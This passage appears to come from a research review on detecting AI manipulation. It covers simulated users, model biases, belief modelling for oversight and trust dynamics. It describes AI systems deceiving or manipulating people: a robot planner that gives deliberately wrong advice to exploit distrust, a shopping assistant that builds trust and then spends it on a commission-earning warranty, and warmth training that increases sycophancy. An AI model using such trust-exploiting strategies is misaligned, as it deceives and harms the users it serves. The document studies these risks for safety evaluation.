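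Both studies used customer-service tasks with goals fixed in advance, but a shopper with a free choice is closer to the warranty example. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant, and then had a "digital twin" of each person repeat the tasks. The twins' decisions about whether to buy closely matched people's (F1 of 0.9), but the person and the twin chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs.

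The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a twin that always bought something would also reach an F1 of 0.9 if 82% of people bought something. The second result is a problem for detecting manipulation, because a shopping assistant's profit usually depends on which product someone buys. But matching the exact product is a strict test in a large catalogue, and a simulator that fails it could still predict that an assistant makes people spend more.

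### Human-like biases

A simulated user must make mistakes to be useful for a definition based on bounded rationality. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases in *The Bias is in the Details*. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and presented the scenarios at five levels of detail. Across more than 2.8 million replies, the models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

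These rates show that models aren't perfectly rational, but a simulated user needs to make the same kinds of errors as a human, and about as often. The profiles of two small Microsoft models, calculated from the study's scores, show how uneven the errors can be.

| Bias | phi-4 | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation (favouring what one already believes) | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | 5.0% | 21.8% |
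| Framing (responding to how a fact is presented) | 17.8% | 73.8% |
| Anchoring (relying on a number already mentioned) | 32.0% | 46.4% |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 51.4% | 61.7% |
| Average over all eight | 26.4% | 43.0% |

A chatbot that exploited confirmation bias might look harmless with either model as the simulated user. One that exploited framing would look about four times as dangerous with Phi-3.5-mini as with phi-4. To choose between the two models, a researcher would need to know how people answer the same scenarios.

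Some of the answers may not be errors. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples is a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average. They count choosing the certain 100 as biased, but a cautious person could do the same without misunderstanding anything.

The usual ways to improve a model tend to reduce the errors this definition relies on. Larger models were generally less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution by up to 8.8%. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes. A researcher can write a weakness back into the persona, as Williams and colleagues did with their "gullible" users, but the results then depend on how well the researcher guessed what gullible people do.

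### How language models change their stated beliefs

A simulated user might have realistic biases but still respond to arguments differently from people. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to support or oppose statements about moral dilemmas and safety, had them talk to another model for ten rounds, and asked again. In the debates, each model argued for its own side. In one persuasion condition, one model used facts to persuade the other. The researchers also measured behaviour by asking each model to choose an action that implied a position.

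| Model | Changed stated belief after debate | Changed stated belief after persuasion with facts | Changed behaviour after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% |

A persuasive system might seem more than twice as effective with GPT-5 as the simulated user as with Claude Sonnet 4. That difference disappears if the researcher measures behaviour instead of stated belief. Some of the difference in stated belief may also come from the persuading models, because Geng and colleagues paired models from different families. Claude often refused the safety requests, which they think made it more likely to persuade its partner that those requests were harmful. The models also spoke as themselves, not as personas, so a simulated user with a persona might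 be easier or harder to persuade.

The most troubling result for a human model is that language models can change their stated positions after reading long political texts, even when no one argues with them. In a test on ten selected topics, Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. The figure was still 90% when Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. They conclude that the overall framing of the material matters more than specific information about the topic. Their search may have missed some related sentences, but the result suggests that a simulated user's beliefs may change without a relevant argument. Simulated users therefore need a control conversation, just as human participants do.

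The available figures don't allow a direct comparison with people. GPT-5 moved an average of 29.4 points on a 100-point scale after persuasion with facts, while British adults in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study moved 10.6 points compared with a control group. The topics differed. The GPT-5 figure also has no control group and counts movement away from the first answer as success, so regression to the mean inflates it. Shen and colleagues tested how well models predict people's belief shifts, but not whether a model playing a person responds as a person would.

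A direct comparison would assign people and simulated users with matching profiles and starting beliefs to the same assistants, with a control conversation for each group. Suppose assistant A moves people's beliefs 12 points and assistant B moves them 4. If the simulated users move 30 and 10 points, the simulator exaggerates the effects but ranks the assistants correctly. Dividing its results by 2.5 would correct them, but the same correction would also have to work for an assistant that wasn't used to calculate it. If the simulated users instead move 10 points for A and 30 for B, the simulator reverses the ranking and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

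Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for agent tests. Researchers can compare systems broadly with simulators, then test the systems with people on a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

### When a model talks to itself

If one model family plays both the assistant and the user, the test becomes partly circular. Both were trained on much of the same text, so the simulated user may find the assistant's phrasing unusually natural and make the same mistakes. Suppose the model gives too much weight to "most people choose the warranty" as evidence that the warranty is worth buying. The assistant uses the line because of this error, and the simulated user accepts it for the same reason. If the researcher also calculates the rational response with that model, the acceptance looks justified and the test misses the error.

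Weak evidence suggests that using the same model for the agent and the customer affects results. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs when GPT-4o played both roles, and 3.3 points when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer. They suggest that closer alignment between the two models may make results more stable. Three runs are too few to establish this, but if the explanation is right, consistent results could reflect the models' similarity rather than the simulation's accuracy.

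Optimisation makes any flaw in the simulator more serious. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 phrasings that have no effect on people, and the simulator's estimates of their effects have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring phrasing will appear to move beliefs by almost 10 points. Running more conversations won't correct this if the simulator always makes the same mistake about that phrasing. Training a system against the simulator automates the search for such mistakes.

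Tests on a simulated user may find quirks that no person shares. Geng and colleagues point out that many methods for changing a model's behaviour use nonsensical strings of text, which would persuade nobody. It is more dangerous to miss influence that works on people but not on the simulator. A developer who trains a chatbot to leave a simulated user's beliefs alone may end up with a chatbot that still influences people in this way. Seshadri and colleagues warn more generally that systems optimised for simulated users may look robust but fail with real ones.

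Using a different model family for the final test would catch quirks specific to one family. Zhou and colleagues agree that consistent results across several simulators increase confidence, but say they can't replace testing on people when the claim is about real users. Different families also learn from overlapping text, so their errors may coincide. The two-squares adversary worked nearly as well on real people as on its human model, but that model was trained on people playing the same game.

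### When an inexact human model is enough

A human model doesn't always have to be exact. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a related problem: how to learn what a person values from their feedback when they may be wrong about what an AI system has done. Their human belief model has four parts:

- a set of features that matter to the person, such as whether code is valid or contains a security flaw
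- the true strength of each feature in whatever the system produced
- the strength the person believes each feature has, given what they saw
- the set of values the person might hold, where a value is a weight for each feature

The true worth of an output and the person's feedback use the same weights but different strengths:

true worth = sum of (true strength × weight)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × weight)

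In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer approves valid code without noticing a security flaw. Suppose the reviewer gives validity a weight of 3 and a security flaw a weight of −5. The feedback is 3, although the code is worth −2. If the reviewer never notices any flaw, the feedback would be the same whether flaws had a weight of −5 or +5, so nobody could tell from it that the reviewer dislikes them. Lang and Forré call this ambiguity. It disappears if the reviewer also notices a flaw in another piece of valid code, because feedback of −2 would then show that the weight is −5. A researcher who knows what the reviewer overlooked can then work out the true worth of the first piece of code. A model that leaves no ambiguity is *complete*.

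All this assumes that the researcher knows the reviewer's belief model. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by allowing a substitute model that *covers* the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for every set of weights the true model allows, the substitute has weights that produce the same true worth and the same feedback. They prove that if the substitute is also complete, any of its weights that fit the person's feedback will give the correct worth for every output.

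Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A substitute with more features can cover more possible people, but a model that covers the true one is always at least as ambiguous. Suppose the substitute divides security flaws into memory errors and injection flaws, while the reviewer dislikes all flaws equally. The substitute can still cover the reviewer by giving both kinds the same weight. But if the reviewer has only noticed memory errors, the feedback doesn't determine the weight for injection flaws. The researcher can restore completeness by requiring the two weights to be equal, which is safe only if the reviewer treats both kinds alike.

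### Could a language model meet the covering condition?

Lang and Forré tentatively propose building a covering model from a large pre-trained model. They prove that a substitute covers the true model if a single linear translation turns its features into the person's, both for what is true and for what the person believes. They see a parallel in sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal numbers into concepts people can interpret.

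Converting the concepts is probably easier than reproducing the person's mistakes, since language models learn from text full of human concepts, but the translation must do both. If a shopper believes a fake deadline, the substitute has to represent both that the deadline is fake and that the shopper thinks it is real. It can do this without treating the deadline as real itself. A model that role-plays shoppers badly might still represent what shoppers believe, so the poor results of simulated users don't rule out the proposal.

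The theorem would also cover only part of what a definition of manipulation needs. A researcher who knew the true worth could calculate how much a system gains from a person's mistake, which is 5 points in the code example. However, Lang and Forré treat the person's values as fixed and assume that the person's feedback is fully known. Their model describes what someone believes after seeing something, but not how ten turns of conversation changed that belief or whether a careful reasoner would have made the same mistake.

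It would also be hard to confirm that a language model meets the condition, because covering is a relation to the true human model, which nobody has. If a person gave feedback that the substitute could not produce with any weights, that would prove the substitute doesn't cover them. But a good fit proves little, since a substitute that is wrong about what the person overlooked can match all their feedback and still give the wrong values. To rule that out, researchers would have to ask people what they believed they had seen.

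## Can trust and rapport be modelled as states that a system manipulates?

Lang and Forré's model holds a person's values fixed, but a user's trust in a chatbot can change with every reply. Trust is a latent state, meaning that it affects what the user does but the system has to infer it. A system that can estimate trust and predict what raises it can use those predictions to plan its replies, much as a recommender can use predictions about a viewer's tastes to plan its recommendations. Human-robot interaction researchers have built such planners, usually assuming that trust depends on how well the robot performs.

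A model of conversation probably needs more than one number for trust, since trust in competence and trust in honesty are separate beliefs, while rapport is a feeling.

| State | What it is | What should change it | What else might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | Belief that the system's answers are right | Its record on similar questions | Confident tone, citations |
| Trust in honesty | Belief that the system isn't hiding facts or aims | Its record when misleading the user would pay | Warmth, agreement |
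| Rapport | Felt closeness and ease | No evidence needed | Small talk, self-disclosure |

A user might think a shopping assistant knows laptops well but suspect that it earns a commission, or enjoy talking to a companion chatbot without trusting its tax advice. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) use earlier theories of persuasion to draw a related distinction between the message and the agent that delivers it. They conclude that people respond to both, so liking or trusting the agent can make a weak message more effective.

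### The Beta trust model

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) models trust with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system can't see the state directly and works from an estimate of it. Each round has four steps.

1. The robot holds an estimate of the person's trust.
2. It makes the recommendation with the highest expected value.
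3. The person follows the recommendation or does something else, and the outcome shows whether the recommendation was right.
4. The robot revises its estimate.

The value in step 2 includes the future:

value of a recommendation = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the trust it leaves behind

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot has a reason to manage trust even if trust is not part of the reward, because later rewards depend on whether the person follows the robot's advice.

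Guo and colleagues represent trust as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

mean trust = α / (α + β)

Someone at Beta(2, 2) has a mean trust of 2/4, or 0.5. If each good outcome adds 1 to α, three good outcomes lead to Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 5/7, or 0.71. A fourth would add only another 0.04, so trust settles as experience accumulates. In their simulations, Guo and colleagues add 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, because failures affect trust more. Two successes then make up for one failure when trust is at 0.5, but it takes four when trust is at 0.67. (The paper's update equation appears to swap success and failure, but its results treat a larger α as higher trust.)

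The robot's estimate of trust changes only with outcomes, which the robot can observe. This makes the "hidden" state unusually easy to track, because the robot doesn't have to infer trust from the person's behaviour.

### Building trust and spending it

Suppose the shopping assistant that earns £10 per warranty can recommend the warranty once, and the user accepts with a probability equal to their mean trust. At Beta(2, 2), recommending it immediately earns £5 on average. If the assistant first answers three questions about laptops correctly, the recommendation earns £7.14 on average. Waiting is still worth more if the assistant discounts its earnings by 10% for each turn of delay, since 0.9³ × £7.14 is £5.21.

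If the user later finds that the warranty was a poor buy, β rises. With a unit increment, the user's trust becomes Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.63. With a double penalty for failure, it becomes Beta(5, 4), with a mean of 0.56. In both cases, the user trusts the assistant more after the bad advice than at the start. If the assistant kept giving three good answers followed by one costly recommendation, mean trust would settle at 0.75 with equal weights or 0.6 with the double penalty. The model counts outcomes without regard to how much was at stake, so several small favours can outweigh a large loss.

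### A robot that exploits distrust

Guo and colleagues studied a planner that learns to mislead a person even though it shares the person's goal. The person and a robot search 15 sites in a town. The robot scans each site and recommends either wearing heavy protective gear or going without it. Wearing the gear wastes time if there is no threat, and going without it leads to injury if there is one.

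Guo and colleagues compared two models of what people do when they don't follow the robot. In the *disuse* model, they ignore it and rely on an earlier intelligence report. In the *reverse psychology* model, they do the opposite of what it recommends. In both models, the probability that a person follows the robot equals their mean trust in it.

The study's penalties for time and injury show why reverse psychology invites manipulation. At a site without a threat, the combined penalty is 50 with gear and 6 without it. Suppose the robot is sure there is no threat and the person's trust is one third.

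honest recommendation (no gear): 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 50 ≈ 35

dishonest recommendation (gear): 1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 6 ≈ 21

The dishonest recommendation keeps the team from wasting time. It also turns out to be wrong, so trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29 in the simulation, and the person becomes even more likely to do the opposite of what the robot recommends next time. The optimal plan therefore has a distrusted robot lower trust further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as useful to it as one who reliably obeys.

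The manipulation disappears under the disuse model. A person who ignores the robot acts on their own information, so the robot gains nothing by recommending the wrong action. The choice of human model affects whether this behaviour appears, as it does in the experiments on human teams in *Learning to Lie*.

Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for recommendations that prove correct, since these build trust. The table gives average results for a simulated person who uses reverse psychology, paired with an accurate robot that knows this. Scores are negative because they add up costs, so a score closer to zero is better.

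| Starting trust | Robot's reward | Team score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Mission and trust bonus | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Mission and trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |

The team did better when the person distrusted the robot at first, because failures lower trust faster than successes raise it, so the robot soon had a predictable partner. The bonus curbed this strategy but made the team's score about 8% worse. It also didn't work at the last site, where no later rounds remained for trust to improve. By then the bonus had almost vanished, because Guo and colleagues set it to shrink from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth.

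These results all come from simulations, with 10,000 runs for each set-up and no human participants. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but not evidence that people respond to robots this way. If the robot wrongly expects reverse psychology from someone who merely ignores its advice, the team scores −809 when trust starts low, compared with −711 when the robot's assumption is correct. The study shows what a planner would do with a particular model of human behaviour, and it gives a reason to check that model before a planner uses it.

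### What changes in dialogue

The robot's advice proves right or wrong at each site, but someone who buys a warranty may wait three years to find out whether it was worth £60. Meanwhile, trust can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model mostly covers the robot's ability, and they suggest adding its benevolence and integrity.

The proposed remedy, a trust bonus, made the robot more honest because only correct recommendations earn it. A chatbot whose reward included users' reported trust could earn the bonus by flattering users or agreeing with them, so the bonus could make it less honest.

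The problem may also be invisible in any single reply. Suppose a student tells the shopping assistant that their old laptop died before an exam. The assistant says that losing notes is awful and agrees that a light model is a sensible choice. Then it recommends the warranty. None of the earlier replies misleads the student, and an assistant with nothing to sell might have written all of them. They are part of a manipulative plan only if the assistant chose them to make the recommendation more effective. One way to check is to remove the commission, retrain the assistant, and see whether it is still as warm before a recommendation.

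Farquhar and colleagues let their recommender build users' loyalty because good service can earn it. That reasoning applies to trust in a conversational model only to the extent that good service raises that trust.

### Attempts to observe the state

A dialogue planner would need to infer trust from text and predict what a person with that level of trust will do. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on conversations between people from counselling, emotional support and requests for charitable donations. For each of 5,943 excerpts, a model answers multiple-choice questions about a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust. In a separate task, the model is given only a description of those six states and picks the continuation that fits them.

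Most of the 14 models tested scored at least 80% overall on inferring states, though Yadav and colleagues report that trust was a particular weakness. Most did no better than chance at picking the continuation, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%, so this limit doesn't apply to all language models. The prediction task is also artificial, because a real planner would have access to the conversation, and models did better as more of it was restored.

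Organisational psychologists divide trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, but Yadav and colleagues merge these into one attribute that reflects the strength of rapport. This makes the trust label harder to use as a state variable, because someone who likes a fundraiser but doubts the charity's figures would have no clear score. GPT-4o wrote the answer options, and people then checked which one was correct. The speakers never reported how much they trusted each other, so a right answer matches what readers infer from the text.

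Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked people directly. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations designed to make them convincing. The trust miscalibration gap is:

gap = average trust with adversarial explanations − average trust with benign explanations

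Here, the benign explanations accompany correct answers and the adversarial ones accompany wrong answers. Someone who could tell them apart would have a large negative gap, so even a gap of zero is a bad sign.

| Reason participants gave for their rating | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |

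People cited the explanation as the reason for about 65% of their ratings, and in those cases the gap wasn't statistically significant. Fan and colleagues infer that users who rely on explanations can't detect errors. Dividing the ratings by stated reason exaggerates this somewhat, because participants gave their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a mistake would often cite their own knowledge instead, so that rating wouldn't be counted among those based on explanations.

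The most trusted wrong answers resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. People generally trusted sycophantic and empathetic explanations less than neutral ones. At least for exam questions, a planner designed to increase trust in its competence would do better with a neutral tone than a friendly one.

Fan and colleagues also found that trust in each answer depended mainly on the current explanation, with little carried over from earlier questions. Trust fell gradually after a run of detected errors and recovered after a run of correct answers. The Beta model can accommodate slow changes, since one success at Beta(100, 50) raises mean trust by only about 0.002, but it can't explain why trust varies so much from one explanation to the next. However, participants rated separate answers and didn't converse with the AI, so there was little chance for a relationship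 to form.

### Small talk with a fellow listener

An experiment on icebreakers comes closer to building rapport first and using it later. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot named Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Some participants first chatted with Yuu, without the persuader, for five turns about another habit, such as sleep or exercise.

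When the agent Yuu said it was convinced, participants who had made small talk with it changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more on a five-point scale than those who had not. Small talk with one agent can apparently help another agent persuade, so a model of rapport may need a separate state for each agent in the conversation. But neither group changed significantly more than participants who talked only to the persuader, and the small talk did not significantly affect how persuasive participants found the persuader. When Yuu remained unconvinced after the small talk, participants' attitudes changed less than when they talked only to the persuader.

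Sasaki and Inaba suggest that the icebreaker may have increased familiarity or trust, but they didn't measure either. The small talk also concerned a habit that the participant had rated poorly, which may have made self-improvement seem more urgent. The questions changed from how people currently ate to how they would like to eat, which probably inflated the measured attitude change in every group.

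### Warmth and attachment

A much larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour a chatbot showed, such as humour, simulated emotion and self-disclosure. The researchers found a direction in a Llama model's activations that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding or subtracting it gave five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely sociable (+1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of these versions every weekday for four weeks.

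The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 |
| Perceived helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |

The chatbot's manner clearly affected rapport. Its effect on reliance was much smaller and only just significant (p = 0.042), and people didn't find the sociable versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure trust in honesty or competence separately, but these results are a reason to model rapport as a different state from either kind of trust.

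Rapport may not be a single state. Over the month, people felt less understood but sadder at the end of conversations, and the sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The effects also didn't increase steadily with the dose. Attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, so a planner designed as if more warmth always builds more rapport would overshoot. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

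Several effects that people worry about or hope for didn't appear. Using the relationship-seeking versions for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with using the colder ones. Users noticed when the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, but the memory mostly had no effect.

Other evidence that warmth builds trust is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured emotional trust and trust in competence separately and found no significant effect of warmth on either. Making answers more contextualised had no significant effect on trust either. However, the changes in style also altered the length and readability of the answers, which could have masked an effect. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is still above average for the scale. If even neutral chatbots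 seem warm, comparing them with warm ones would miss much of the effect of warmth.

Warmth can also affect how much trust a model deserves. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They trained five models on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, this raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the overall average.)

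Three of the models had a control version, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which means a developer could miss the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models' answers but did not measure how much users trusted the models. If users take warmth as a sign of reliability, though, they would trust these models more even though the models are less reliable. A developer who only wanted a friendlier chatbot would produce this mismatch without planning to.

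### When growing trust is warranted

A user who trusts a system more because it keeps giving good advice may be reasoning correctly. With unit increments, the Beta update matches the formula for ideal beliefs about an AI's accuracy, so someone who starts at Beta(2, 2) should move from 0.5 to 0.71 after three correct answers. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, a person who started out fairly trusting ended up trusting a more accurate robot more. When the robot was exploiting a distrustful person's reverse psychology, better accuracy slightly lowered final trust, from 0.24 to 0.22.

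The formula gives a misleading answer when a system chooses when to be reliable. The shopping assistant's three correct answers are good evidence about its advice on laptops, but weak evidence about its advice on a warranty that earns it a commission. A careful user would keep separate tallies, perhaps Beta(5, 2) for ordinary questions and Beta(2, 2) for anything the assistant is selling, but can only do so if they know about the commission. A user who knows about it and still trusts the warranty recommendation at 0.71 makes the kind of predictable error that the bounded-rationality definition requires. Researchers could look for this error by comparing how often users accept advice with how often the advice is good, separately for cases where bad advice would benefit the system.

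Rapport is harder to judge, because enjoying a conversation isn't a claim that could be false. Rapport contributes to an error only when users treat it as evidence. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, yet rated it 4.3 points less helpful. This looks like reliance without good reason, though people with personal problems also have more advice to act on than people debating policy.

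A cleaner test would give one group a warm assistant and another group an equally accurate neutral one, then make both assistants less accurate halfway through. If both groups noticed the errors equally often but users of the warm assistant kept following its advice for longer, they would be relying on rapport in place of evidence.
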